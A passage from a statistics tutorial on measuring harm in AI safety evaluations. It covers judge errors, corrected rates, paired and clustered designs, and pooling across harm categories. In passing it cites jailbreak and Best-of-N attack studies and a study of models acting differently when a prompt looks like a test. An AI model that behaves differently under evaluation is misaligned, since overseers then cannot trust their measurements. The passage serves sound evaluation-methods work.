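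They also tested Beta forecasts based on 64 attempts. On a set of school maths problems, the forecast understated the share left unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of more than 85. One problem had a success rate of 0.13% and all the others had rates above 20%, a pattern that a single Beta curve can't reproduce. The error was only about 0.2 percentage points, which would be negligible by Feng and colleagues' measure. It matters more to an evaluator who cares about the few prompts where attempts rarely succeed than to one who cares about the overall success rate.

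A cruder bound needs no assumption about the tail. Let a and b be the Clopper-Pearson limits for the share of prompts that give no harmful answer in n attempts. Singh and Singh show that, for any larger number of attempts k, the share that give no harmful answer lies between a^(k/n) and b with at least the same confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 prompts give no harmful answer in 20 attempts each. The limits are 50% and 70%, so the chance of harm within 100 attempts is between 30% and 97%.

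All of these methods, including the unbiased estimator, assume that attempts on the same prompt are independent and have a constant chance of success. They may underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from each refusal, and overestimate it when a service blocks users after several suspicious requests. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt doesn't change the chance of harm. A judge's false positives also accumulate over attempts, so a large k can make a safe model look dangerous.

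The choice of method affects how an evaluator should divide a fixed number of attempts among prompts. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the most precise estimate of α came from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. That plan is efficient if the Beta model is right, but it allows direct estimates only up to k = 10. Estimating the chance of harm over 100 attempts without relying on the model requires at least 100 attempts per prompt, so the same total covers only 100 prompts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) found that the usual curve-fitting methods predict poorly when data are limited. Singh and Singh recommend reporting any forecast beyond the sample separately from the direct estimates, along with the range of values that the data allow.

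## How a judge's mistakes change ratios and log-odds

If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, a true 50% reduction in harm can look like a 28% reduction, however many prompts the evaluator uses. Human labels can be used to correct this error, but the corrected ratio is often very uncertain when harm is rare. When comparing two models, having people check only the answers that the judge flagged is often cheaper and more precise.

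### What the observed rate converges on

If a model's true harm rate is p and the judge's true and false positive rates are TPR and FPR, the observed rate converges on

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

Suppose the true harm rate is 3% for the old model and 1.5% for the new one, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02. In every 100 answers from the old model, the judge correctly flags 2.7 harmful ones and wrongly flags 1.94 harmless ones, so the observed rate is 4.64%. For the new model, the figures are 1.35 and 1.97, so the observed rate is 3.32%.

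| Metric | True value | Value the judge's labels give |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate (old, new) | 3%, 1.5% | 4.64%, 3.32% |
| Difference | −1.5 points | −1.32 points |
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Percentage reduction | 50% | 28% |
| Odds ratio | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Log-odds (old, new) | −3.48, −4.18 | −3.02, −3.37 |
| Chance of harm in ten attempts (old, new) | 26.3%, 14.0% | 37.8%, 28.7% |

The observed share is a consistent estimate of q, not p, so more prompts only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With 40,000 prompts per model, the 95% interval for the risk ratio would be about 0.67 to 0.77, well above 0.5.

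The difference between the rates suffers least. Subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the constant FPR and leaves (TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₀), so the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.88 whatever the rates are. Dividing that result by q₀ gives the observed reduction:

observed reduction = true reduction × (1 − FPR/q₀).

Here FPR/q₀ is 0.02/0.0464, or 43%, so the observed percentage reduction in harmful answers is only 57% of the true one. Even a new model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to give them only 57% less often than the old one. Its observed log-odds would be −3.89, although its true log-odds are minus infinity.

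Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, derive an equivalent formula for medical databases, in which the observed risk ratio depends on the judge only through TPR/FPR. That ratio is 45 in this example. For a true 50% reduction to be measured as at least 45%, it would have to be about 300, which means an FPR of 0.3% if the TPR is 0.9.

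### Missed harms and false positives

If the judge has no false positives, the observed rate is TPR × p, and the TPR cancels from the risk ratio. For example, a judge that missed half of all harmful answers but never flagged a harmless one would report true rates of 3% and 1.5% as 1.5% and 0.75%, and the ratio would still be 0.5. If the judge instead caught every harmful answer but wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, the same 50% reduction would appear as 30%. False positives distort the ratio this much because harmless answers greatly outnumber harmful ones, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them adds many flags.

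The distortion is smaller when the outcome is more common, but it can still be large. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example in which 10% of people exposed to a risk factor have a medical event, compared with 5% of other people. If the records have a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the measured relative risk is 1.46 instead of the true value of 2.

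If a judge misses the same share of harms in both groups, the difference between their harm rates shrinks by that share. The odds ratio stays roughly the same only when harm is rare. In a hypothetical trial from *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others respond. Missing half of the responders in each group would leave the ratio of response rates at 2, but cut the difference from 40 points to 20 and the odds ratio from 6 to 2.7.

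*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports the same contrast in simulated vaccine studies. When the test had no false positives and missed the same share of cases in both groups, the median estimated odds ratio was 1.01 to 1.03 times the true one. With a false positive rate of 1%, it was 1.08 to 1.38 times the true one, which made the vaccine look less effective.

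### When the judge errs differently on two models

A judge's mistakes can make a real improvement look smaller, but if its error rates differ between models, they can also create a difference where there is none. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5 and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Equal accuracy does not make the comparison fair, because a larger share of the judge's mistakes on the second system are false positives.

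Small differences in the judge's false positive rate (FPR) matter more when harm is rare. If both models had a true harm rate of 3%, but the judge's FPR was 2% on the old model and 0.5% on the new one, the new model would appear 31% less harmful.

A judge's error rate can differ between models and between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this error with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that false positives especially inflate the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request.

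That study collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside this count, but the counts give 22%.) On a balanced subset of the outputs, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This is a harsh test because one judge had already flagged every output, so it does not show that judges are near chance on ordinary outputs, most of which are plain refusals.

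Different judges can produce different results from the same outputs. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) relabelled about 23,000 outputs from Garak, a program that tests models for vulnerabilities. Garak's own judges, which are mostly simple rules, disagreed with a language-model judge on more than 5% of outputs in 22 of 25 attack categories. In six categories, they disagreed on more than half of the outputs. Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge can move a reported success rate by up to 33% in either direction.

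High agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is accurate. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 62 of 400 responses as unsafe and a DeepSeek-based judge flagged 49. They agreed on 90% of the responses, mainly because both considered most of them safe, but only 36 responses were flagged by both. If Llama Guard is right, the DeepSeek judge has a TPR of 58%. If the DeepSeek judge is right, Llama Guard has a TPR of 73% and an FPR of 7.4%. Comparing two automatic judges doesn't show which one is right.

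### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The formula for the judge-corrected rate is known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978:

p̂ = (q̂ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the old model, (4.64% − 2%)/0.88 recovers the true 3%. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a calibration set, meaning outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

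The corrected rate is itself a ratio, and its denominator, Youden's J, approaches zero as the judge approaches random guessing. The numerator can also be negative. If this judge had flagged 12 of 400 answers from the old model and 6 of 400 from the new one, as in the running example, the corrected rates would be 1.1% and −0.6%. Rounding the negative rate up to zero would turn a 50% reduction in flagged answers into a 100% reduction in the corrected rate. Even if the new model's true rate is 1.5% and the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly, about 4% of 400-prompt evaluations will give a negative estimate.

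*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the delta-method variance of the corrected rate:

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where n is the number of test prompts and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration set. When harm is rare, p² is tiny, so uncertainty about the TPR hardly matters. With 400 prompts and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the old model's corrected rate is 3% with a standard error of 2.0 points. The FPR contributes 62% of the variance and the TPR less than 1%.

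It is therefore better to label more harmless outputs than harmful ones. In this example, the variance is lowest with about 15 harmless calibration outputs for every harmful one. The paper's simpler allocation rule, which assumes a nearly perfect judge, gives about nine.

In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 test outputs, 200 calibration outputs and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, intervals based on this variance had coverage close to 95% at every true rate. Intervals based on the raw labels had coverage near zero at most rates. The paper estimates that about 200 human labels can give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but an interval that wide is of little use for a harm rate of 3%. Estimating that rate to within 1 point would take about 915 harmless calibration outputs, even with a much better judge and unlimited test prompts. People could get the same precision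 without a judge by labelling about 1,120 random outputs.

### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels instead of the judge's error rates. People label a random sample of the model's outputs, and the judge labels that sample and many more. The more flexible version, PPI++, estimates the harm rate as

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate in the sample).

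Suppose people find that 3.5% of a sample of 400 outputs is harmful. The judge flags 5.5% of the same sample but only 4.64% of 40,000 other outputs. The sample evidently contains an unusually high share of suspicious outputs, so the 3.5% figure is probably too high. Subtracting λ = 0.57 times the difference between the judge's two rates lowers the estimate to 3.0%.

The original PPI sets λ to 1, while PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. With such a judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a number close to zero, so its estimate can become very large. PPI++ avoids this problem because it has no such denominator.

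Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variances of all these estimators. For the example judge, with 400 random outputs from each model labelled by people and unlimited judge labels, their formulas give these standard errors:

| Method | Old model (3%) | New model (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.85 points | 0.61 points |
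| Rogan–Gladen | 0.84 points | 0.82 points |
| PPI | 0.74 points | 0.72 points |
| PPI++ | 0.60 points | 0.49 points |

For the new model, the Rogan–Gladen correction would do worse than ignoring the judge and using only the human labels. In large samples, PPI++ always does at least as well as the human labels alone, but for the new model it reduces the number of human labels needed by only about a third.

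Chen and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200. The Rogan–Gladen estimates were noticeably biased with 20 human labels. When the judge correctly labelled only 60% of harmful outputs and 60% of harmless ones, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, with about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. On these votes, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. In some cases, intervals from the raw judge labels never contained the true value.

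*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* obtained much narrower Rogan–Gladen intervals, 18 to 27 points wide, from other Chatbot Arena data, so the method is not always so imprecise. We can learn little about rare harms from either set of results, because the lowest true rate in Chen and colleagues' simulations was 10% and the Chatbot Arena win rates they studied were close to 50%.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the calibration and test sets contain different shares of harmful outputs. Safety researchers often collect extra harmful examples to study a judge's errors. If half of the calibration outputs were harmful, the example judge would flag 46% of them. PPI would add the 4-point difference to the old model's observed 4.64%, giving 8.64%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would stay at 3%, because it uses the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs separately.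 This works only if those error rates are the same in both sets.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for evaluators with few human labels. It estimates the harm rate, TPR and FPR together, but restricts TPR and FPR to plausible ranges computed from the human labels. The restriction adds some bias but reduces the variance. The mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when outputs were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

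### Two models, one calibration set

Reusing the old model's calibration set to correct the new model's harm rate can misstate the reduction in harm. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of the old model's harmless answers but only 1% of the new model's, and the new model's observed harm rate is 2.34%. Correcting that rate with the old model's FPR gives 0.38% instead of 1.5%, so a 50% reduction looks like 87%.

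Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. When the calibration set comes from another model, the bias in the corrected rate is

[ p × (TPR − TPR′) + (1 − p) × (FPR − FPR′) ] / (TPR′ − FPR′),

where the marked rates are those of the model in the calibration set. A larger calibration set does not reduce this bias, and a weak judge magnifies it. PPI++ offers no escape, because Fiedler proves that adapting it to a shared calibration set turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

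Fiedler tested the methods by comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on exam questions with known answers. The judge saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
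| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate sets | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate sets | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

Correction with a shared calibration set made the raw results worse in both subjects and gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. In biology, the gap in Youden's J between Gemma 3 (0.09) and Qwen 2.5 (0.38) was a clear warning. In maths, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the gap included zero, but the shared correction also failed. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration set.

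PPI++ did best overall, but its biology interval also missed the true lead, possibly because Fiedler split the questions into calibration and test sets only once. PPI++ is nearly unbiased over many random splits, but it relies heavily on the human labels when the judge is weak, so an unrepresentative calibration set can skew its estimate.

### When the judge flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the agent's automatic quality check reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for an observed rate of zero is −FPR/(TPR − FPR). This is zero or negative for any judge that is better than chance, so no choice of error rates for such a judge can recover the defects.

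Finding zero harms is still informative if the judge is known to catch most of them. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and flags none of 400 answers, the rule of three limits the true rate to about 0.75%/0.9, or 0.83%. In the coffee case, the check caught none of the 23 known defects, so its TPR could be zero and the absence of flags sets no limit on the defect rate.

A design fault was part of the cause. The check's pass-or-fail result depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on the language model's notes or the quality scores. The model often described problems in those notes, including in 125 of 220 conversations in a later set.

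Zhang and colleagues also show how much a correction can depend on an unmeasured error rate. If a check with a TPR of 20% reports defects in 10% of cases, the corrected rate is 50% with an FPR of zero but 33% with an FPR of 5%. They call these figures rough illustrations because they never measured the FPR and they estimated the TPR by counting recurring types of defect instead of individual defects.

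### A corrected risk ratio

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, dividing one corrected rate by the other cancels the TPR − FPR in their denominators:

corrected risk ratio = (q̂₁ − FPR) / (q̂₀ − FPR).

Suppose the judge flags 133 of 4,000 answers from the new model and 186 of 4,000 from the old one. The uncorrected ratio of the flag rates is 0.72, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.89. If the judge also flagged 20 of 1,000 harmless calibration outputs, its estimated false positive rate is 2%. Subtracting 2 percentage points from each model's flag rate leaves 1.325% and 2.65%, so the corrected ratio is 0.5.

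The corrected denominator is small and noisy, so Fieller's method is a suitable way to compute the interval. The same error in the FPR affects both the numerator and the denominator, so the interval contains every ratio θ for which

[ (q̂₁ − FPR) − θ(q̂₀ − FPR) ]² ≤ 3.84 × [ V₁ + θ²V₀ + (1 − θ)²V_F ],

where V₁, V₀ and V_F are the variances of the two observed rates and the estimated FPR. The interval depends on the size of the calibration set:

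| Harmless calibration outputs (flagged) | 95% interval for the corrected ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 (2) | 0 to 0.84 |
| 1,000 (20) | 0.15 to 0.79 |
| 10,000 (200) | 0.27 to 0.79 |
| FPR known exactly | 0.28 to 0.79 |

The first interval leaves out ratios that would require negative harm rates. All four intervals exclude 1, because V_F drops out of the formula when θ is 1. Uncertainty about a shared FPR affects the estimated size of the reduction, but not whether there is one.

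That advantage disappears if the FPR may differ between the models. If each model has its own set of 1,000 harmless outputs, with 20 flagged in each set, the interval widens to between 0.11 and 1.09. If the models share one set of 1,000 harmless outputs but have only 400 test prompts each, with 13 and 19 answers flagged, the interval runs from 0 to 2.5.

Checking the flagged outputs is often a better use of human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people consider harmful. The corrected rate, TPR × p, still leaves out the harms the judge missed, but the TPR cancels from the ratio if it is the same for both models. The evaluator must measure precision separately for each model, because multiplying both rates by the same number would leave the ratio at 0.72.

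In the example with 4,000 prompts per model, people would check 319 flagged answers and should find about 54 harmful ones from the new model and 108 from the old one. The ratio is again 0.5, but the interval is now 0.36 to 0.69. This interval is about half as wide as the one from an FPR measured on 1,000 calibration outputs. It requires about a third as many human labels and remains valid if the FPR differs between the models.

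The remaining assumption, that the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from both models, takes a lot of work to test. Only about six of the new model's 3,867 unflagged answers would be harmful, so people would have to read hundreds of answers to find one the judge had missed.

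## Shared prompts, repeated samples and pooled categories

In the running example, the interval of 0.19 to 1.32 for the risk ratio assumes that the two models answered separate prompts. Most evaluations give every model the same prompts. If the new model's six failures all occur on prompts where the old model also failed, the interval narrows to about 0.28 to 0.88, which excludes 1. The two harm rates and their own intervals stay the same, so they are not enough to determine the ratio's uncertainty, which also depends on whether the errors in the two estimates are correlated.

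### Two models on the same prompts

Let a be the number of prompts on which both models give a harmful answer, b the number on which only the new model does, and c the number on which only the old model does. The new model then has a + b harmful answers and the old one has a + c. The variance of the log ratio is the sum of the two logarithms' variances minus twice their covariance. By the delta method, the covariance is

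a / [(a + b)(a + c)] − 1/n.

Subtracting twice this from the unpaired variance removes every term in n and leaves

variance of the log ratio ≈ (b + c) / [(a + b)(a + c)].

The numerator counts only the prompts on which the models disagree. With 6 and 12 harmful answers, the overlap has the following effect.

| Both fail (a) | Only new fails (b) | Only old fails (c) | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
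| 0 | 6 | 12 | 0.19 to 1.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.22 to 1.11 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.28 to 0.88 |

When the two models have no failures in common, the paired interval is almost the same as the unpaired one. If they failed independently, they would share only 0.18 failures on average, so zero is close to the number expected under independence.

The log method is rough when the models disagree on only six prompts. PSI AIMS's software guide *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* recommends score methods because they have better coverage. With full overlap, the paired score interval is 0.25 to 0.82. The standard error of the difference between the rates also falls, from 1.05 to 0.61 percentage points. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision and asks evaluators to publish the correlation between the models' scores.

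Without that correlation, readers cannot work out the interval themselves. As Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, point out, two proportions and a sample size are enough for unpaired data but not for paired data. They show how to recover the missing counts from a p-value. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, uses

z = (c − b) / √(b + c).

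If a report gives 12 and 6 harmful answers on the same prompts and a McNemar p-value of 0.014, then z is about 2.45. The number of prompts on which the two results disagree, b + c, is therefore (6/2.45)², or about 6, which means that all 6 prompts in the smaller set were also among the 12. A p-value of 0.16 would imply 18 disagreements and no overlap.

Pairing requires identical prompts, and separate studies often use different ones. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that common jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500 prompts and that researchers often test on a subset, sometimes as few as 40, without documenting how they chose it.

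### Several answers to the same prompt

Suppose the old model answers each of the 400 prompts five times and 60 of the 2,000 answers are harmful. Treating these as 2,000 independent trials gives a standard error of 0.38 percentage points, which is right only if every prompt has the same chance of a harmful answer. If 12 prompts failed all five times and the others never did, the repeated answers would give no extra information about other prompts of the same kind, and the standard error would be 0.85 points, the same as with one answer per prompt.

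The intraclass correlation ρ measures where an evaluation lies between these extremes. For yes-or-no results, it is the variance of the prompts' true harm rates divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if all prompts have the same rate and 1 if each prompt always or never fails. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the overall rate exceeds the independent-trials value by a factor called the design effect:

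1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for five answers per prompt is 3, so the 2,000 answers are equivalent to 667 independent ones and the standard error is 0.66 points. Even unlimited answers to the same 400 prompts would be equivalent to only 800 independent ones (400/0.5).

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt were correlated (ρ = 0.258), which gave a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were statistically equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

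Safety labels also cluster by prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled answers to 876 harmful requests and labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, all five of Llama 3.1 8B's answers got the same label for 76% of requests. If every request had the model's average refusal rate of 79%, all five labels would match for only about a third of requests.

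More answers per prompt improve the estimate for a fixed set of prompts, but the design effect applies when the estimand is the rate over all prompts of the same kind. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times, the correct standard error for the wider population of tasks was 7.3 percentage points, while treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5. Further attempts at the same tasks would shrink the 2.5 towards zero, even though the evaluation would still cover only 20 tasks.

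A cluster can include more than one prompt, such as a request with its paraphrases and translations. In one part of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, 670 judged answers came from 52 distinct prompts. Miller found that accounting for clustering made standard errors 1.1 to 3 times as large on three capability tests with related questions.

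Asking the same judge to rate an item again also adds little information, because the judge mostly repeats its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

### Clustering and ratios

*The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (Nath, Saha and Wang, 2022) adapts the standard intervals for a risk ratio from separate prompts by replacing the sample sizes and counts with effective ones. Suppose the new model gives 30 harmful answers in 2,000 and the old one gives 60 in 2,000, with a design effect of 3 for both. Dividing by 3 gives effective counts of 10 and 20 in 667. The log method's interval then widens from 0.32–0.77 to 0.24–1.06, which includes 1, so the apparent reduction is no longer statistically significant.

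The same correction can be badly wrong when both models answer the same prompts. Hard prompts raise both models' rates, and much of that variation cancels out of the ratio. Suppose ρ is 0.5 for the old model and the new model's harm rate is exactly half the old one's on every prompt. The interval is then about 0.35 to 0.71, narrower than if all the answers were independent. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about its own model comparisons and tests them by shuffling the outcomes within each prompt instead of applying the design effect.

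One formula covers both situations on shared prompts. For each prompt, let y₁ and y₀ be the shares of the new and old models' answers that are harmful, and compute

d = y₁/p̂₁ − y₀/p̂₀.

The standard error of the log ratio is approximately the standard deviation of d across prompts, divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With one answer per model, this gives almost exactly the paired formula above.

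A bootstrap can do the same job without a formula, as long as it resamples whole prompts and keeps every answer from both models each time a prompt is drawn. The library *evalci* offers this resampling. In *Who Gets Named*, resampling single answers instead made some intervals about a third too narrow. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models as defenders against AI-written scams, resamples 20 scenario families and preserves the pairing by using the same draws for every model.

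*Beyond Detection* leaves out resamples in which a metric's denominator is zero. For a risk ratio, that rule would remove the most extreme results. If all the old model's harmful answers came from three of 400 prompts, about 5% of resamples would contain none of those prompts, and excluding them would make the ratio's upper confidence limit too low.

Rare harms also destabilise bootstrapped regressions. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. It fits a logistic regression to 20 items with 84 answers each. For one effect on harmful compliance, the ordinary p-value was 0.025, but resampling whole items gave 0.18, because harmful compliance barely varied in a few resamples. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result and reports that the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. The direction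 therefore looks fairly stable, but 20 items are too few to trust either p-value much.

### Pooling categories

Safety reports often group prompts by category of harm. An evaluator can then compute a single ratio from the two pooled rates, or compute a ratio for each category and average them. Suppose the running example has four categories of 100 prompts each.

| Category | Harmful, old model | Harmful, new model | New ÷ old | Old ÷ new |
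|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 8 |
| Hacking | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Drugs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Harassment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All prompts | 12 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average of the four ratios | | | 1.16 | 2.75 |

The average of the new-to-old ratios is 1.16, which would make the new model 16% more harmful than the old one. Averaging the old-to-new ratios instead would make the old model 2.75 times as harmful as the new one. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios removes this contradiction and gives a new-to-old ratio of 0.71. But this method still gives a category with three harmful answers as much weight as one with nine, and it fails if any count is zero.

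The pooled ratio weights each category's ratio by the number of harmful answers the old model gave in that category, so it estimates the change in total harm for this mix of prompts. A developer who wants improvement in every category needs the separate results, because neither average shows that two categories may have got worse.

The Mantel–Haenszel estimator compares the models within categories before combining the results. If a category has x₁ harmful answers in n₁ prompts for the new model, x₀ in n₀ for the old one, and N prompts in total, the estimated risk ratio is

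[ sum of x₁n₀/N ] / [ sum of x₀n₁/N ],

where both sums run over the categories. It equals the pooled ratio if both models get the same number of prompts in each category.

Another common method weights each category by the inverse of its estimated variance, but it can fail when events are rare. For a difference between rates, a category that happens to have few events also has a small estimated variance, so it gets too much weight. In *On Inconsistency of the Common Rate Difference Estimators from Sparse Follow-up Data*, Sato (1992) reanalysed cancer deaths among smelter workers exposed to arsenic, in 13 groups by age and period. The excess death rate from high exposure was 5.9 per 1,000 person-years by the Mantel–Haenszel method but 3.4 by inverse-variance weighting. After Sato merged the groups into three, the figures were 5.8 and 5.6.

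### When a change of mix reverses the result

Pooled rates can mislead if the models face different mixes of prompts. Larsen found a compliance rate of 45.9% for copyright requests, the highest of 12 categories. The overall counts in the running example could arise as follows.

| Requests | Old model | New model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2.0 |
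| Other | 2 of 300 (0.67%) | 4 of 390 (1.03%) | 1.5 |
| All | 12 of 400 (3%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 0.5 |

The new model is more harmful in both categories but looks half as harmful overall, because it received only a tenth as many copyright requests. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Chance could explain differences between counts this small, but the reversal would remain even if each cell had a hundred times as many prompts. The Mantel–Haenszel ratio is 1.74, between the two category ratios.

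Simpson's paradox cannot occur if both models answer the same prompts equally often. It is a risk when someone compares harm rates from two reports that used different subsets of a benchmark, or from two months of user conversations. Matching the mix of prompts makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't establish which mix best represents real use.

### When more prompts do not help

An analyst may try to adjust for the difficulty of every prompt by giving each one its own baseline in a logistic regression:

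log-odds of harm = baseline of the prompt + effect of the new model.

If each model answers each prompt once, the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, which picks the values that make the data most probable, converges on the square of the true odds ratio. IARC's *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, derives this result for matched patients. For prompts, the argument runs as follows:

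1. Prompts on which the models agree drop out. The fit can match two harmless or two harmful answers perfectly by making the baseline infinitely low or high, whatever the effect of the new model.
2. On a prompt with exactly one harmful answer, the two fitted probabilities must add up to 1. If the effect is β, the baseline must therefore be −β/2, which makes the new model's log-odds +β/2.
3. The fit must also match the new model's total number of harmful answers. Its fitted probability on these prompts is therefore b/(b + c), which corresponds to odds of b/c.
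4. Those odds equal e^(β/2), so the estimated odds ratio, e^β, is (b/c)².

The correct estimate is b/c. If the models' harm rates on a prompt are p₁ and p₀, the chance that only the new model fails is p₁(1 − p₀), and the chance that only the old one fails is p₀(1 − p₁). Their ratio is the odds ratio, which the regression assumes is the same for every prompt. Statisticians call b/c the conditional estimate because it uses only the prompts on which exactly one model failed. IARC's *Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data* notes that the Mantel–Haenszel method gives the same estimate when each pair is its own category.

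Suppose only the new model fails on 3,000 prompts and only the old one fails on 6,000. The conditional odds ratio is 0.5, but an ordinary fit with a separate baseline for each prompt gives 0.25, so a 50% reduction in the odds appears as 75%. Ten times as many prompts would not correct this, because each one adds a baseline that the fit must estimate from only two answers. In IARC's example of oestrogen use and cancer, 29 pairs differed in one direction and 3 in the other. The conditional odds ratio is 9.7, while the ordinary fit would give 93.

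Repeated answers reduce the bias. IARC calculated that a true odds ratio of 2 is estimated as about 2.5 when every matched set has two observations on each side, and is overestimated by about 4% when each side has ten. For a true odds ratio of 10, the bias is still about 15% with ten observations on each side.

Evaluators run this risk when they enter prompt identity as an ordinary categorical variable, or estimate an unconstrained difficulty for every prompt from only a few models' answers. Hundreds of categories with a few prompts each can cause the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues used a separate baseline for each model and setting, which is much safer because their data averaged about 2,500 runs per combination.

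A random-effects model avoids the problem by treating the baselines as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. It estimates the mean and spread of that distribution instead of 400 separate baselines. Its estimate is consistent if the assumed distribution is right, but that assumption is hard to check when most prompts never produce harm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses random effects to compare several models at once and recovers the usual paired test as a special case.

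The conditional estimate requires no assumption about the baselines, but it uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. With full overlap in the running example, b is 0 and c is 6, so the conditional odds ratio is 0, with an upper limit of 0.85. The paired risk ratio is still 0.5. It also avoids the squaring problem because it doesn't involve estimating baselines, and it directly measures the change in the overall harm rate.

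## Time horizons and normalised gaps

In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide partly because the formula for a time horizon divides by a fitted slope, which can be close to zero. Metrics that express a score as a share of the gap between two other scores have the same problem when that gap is little larger than its own error.

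### The curve behind a time horizon

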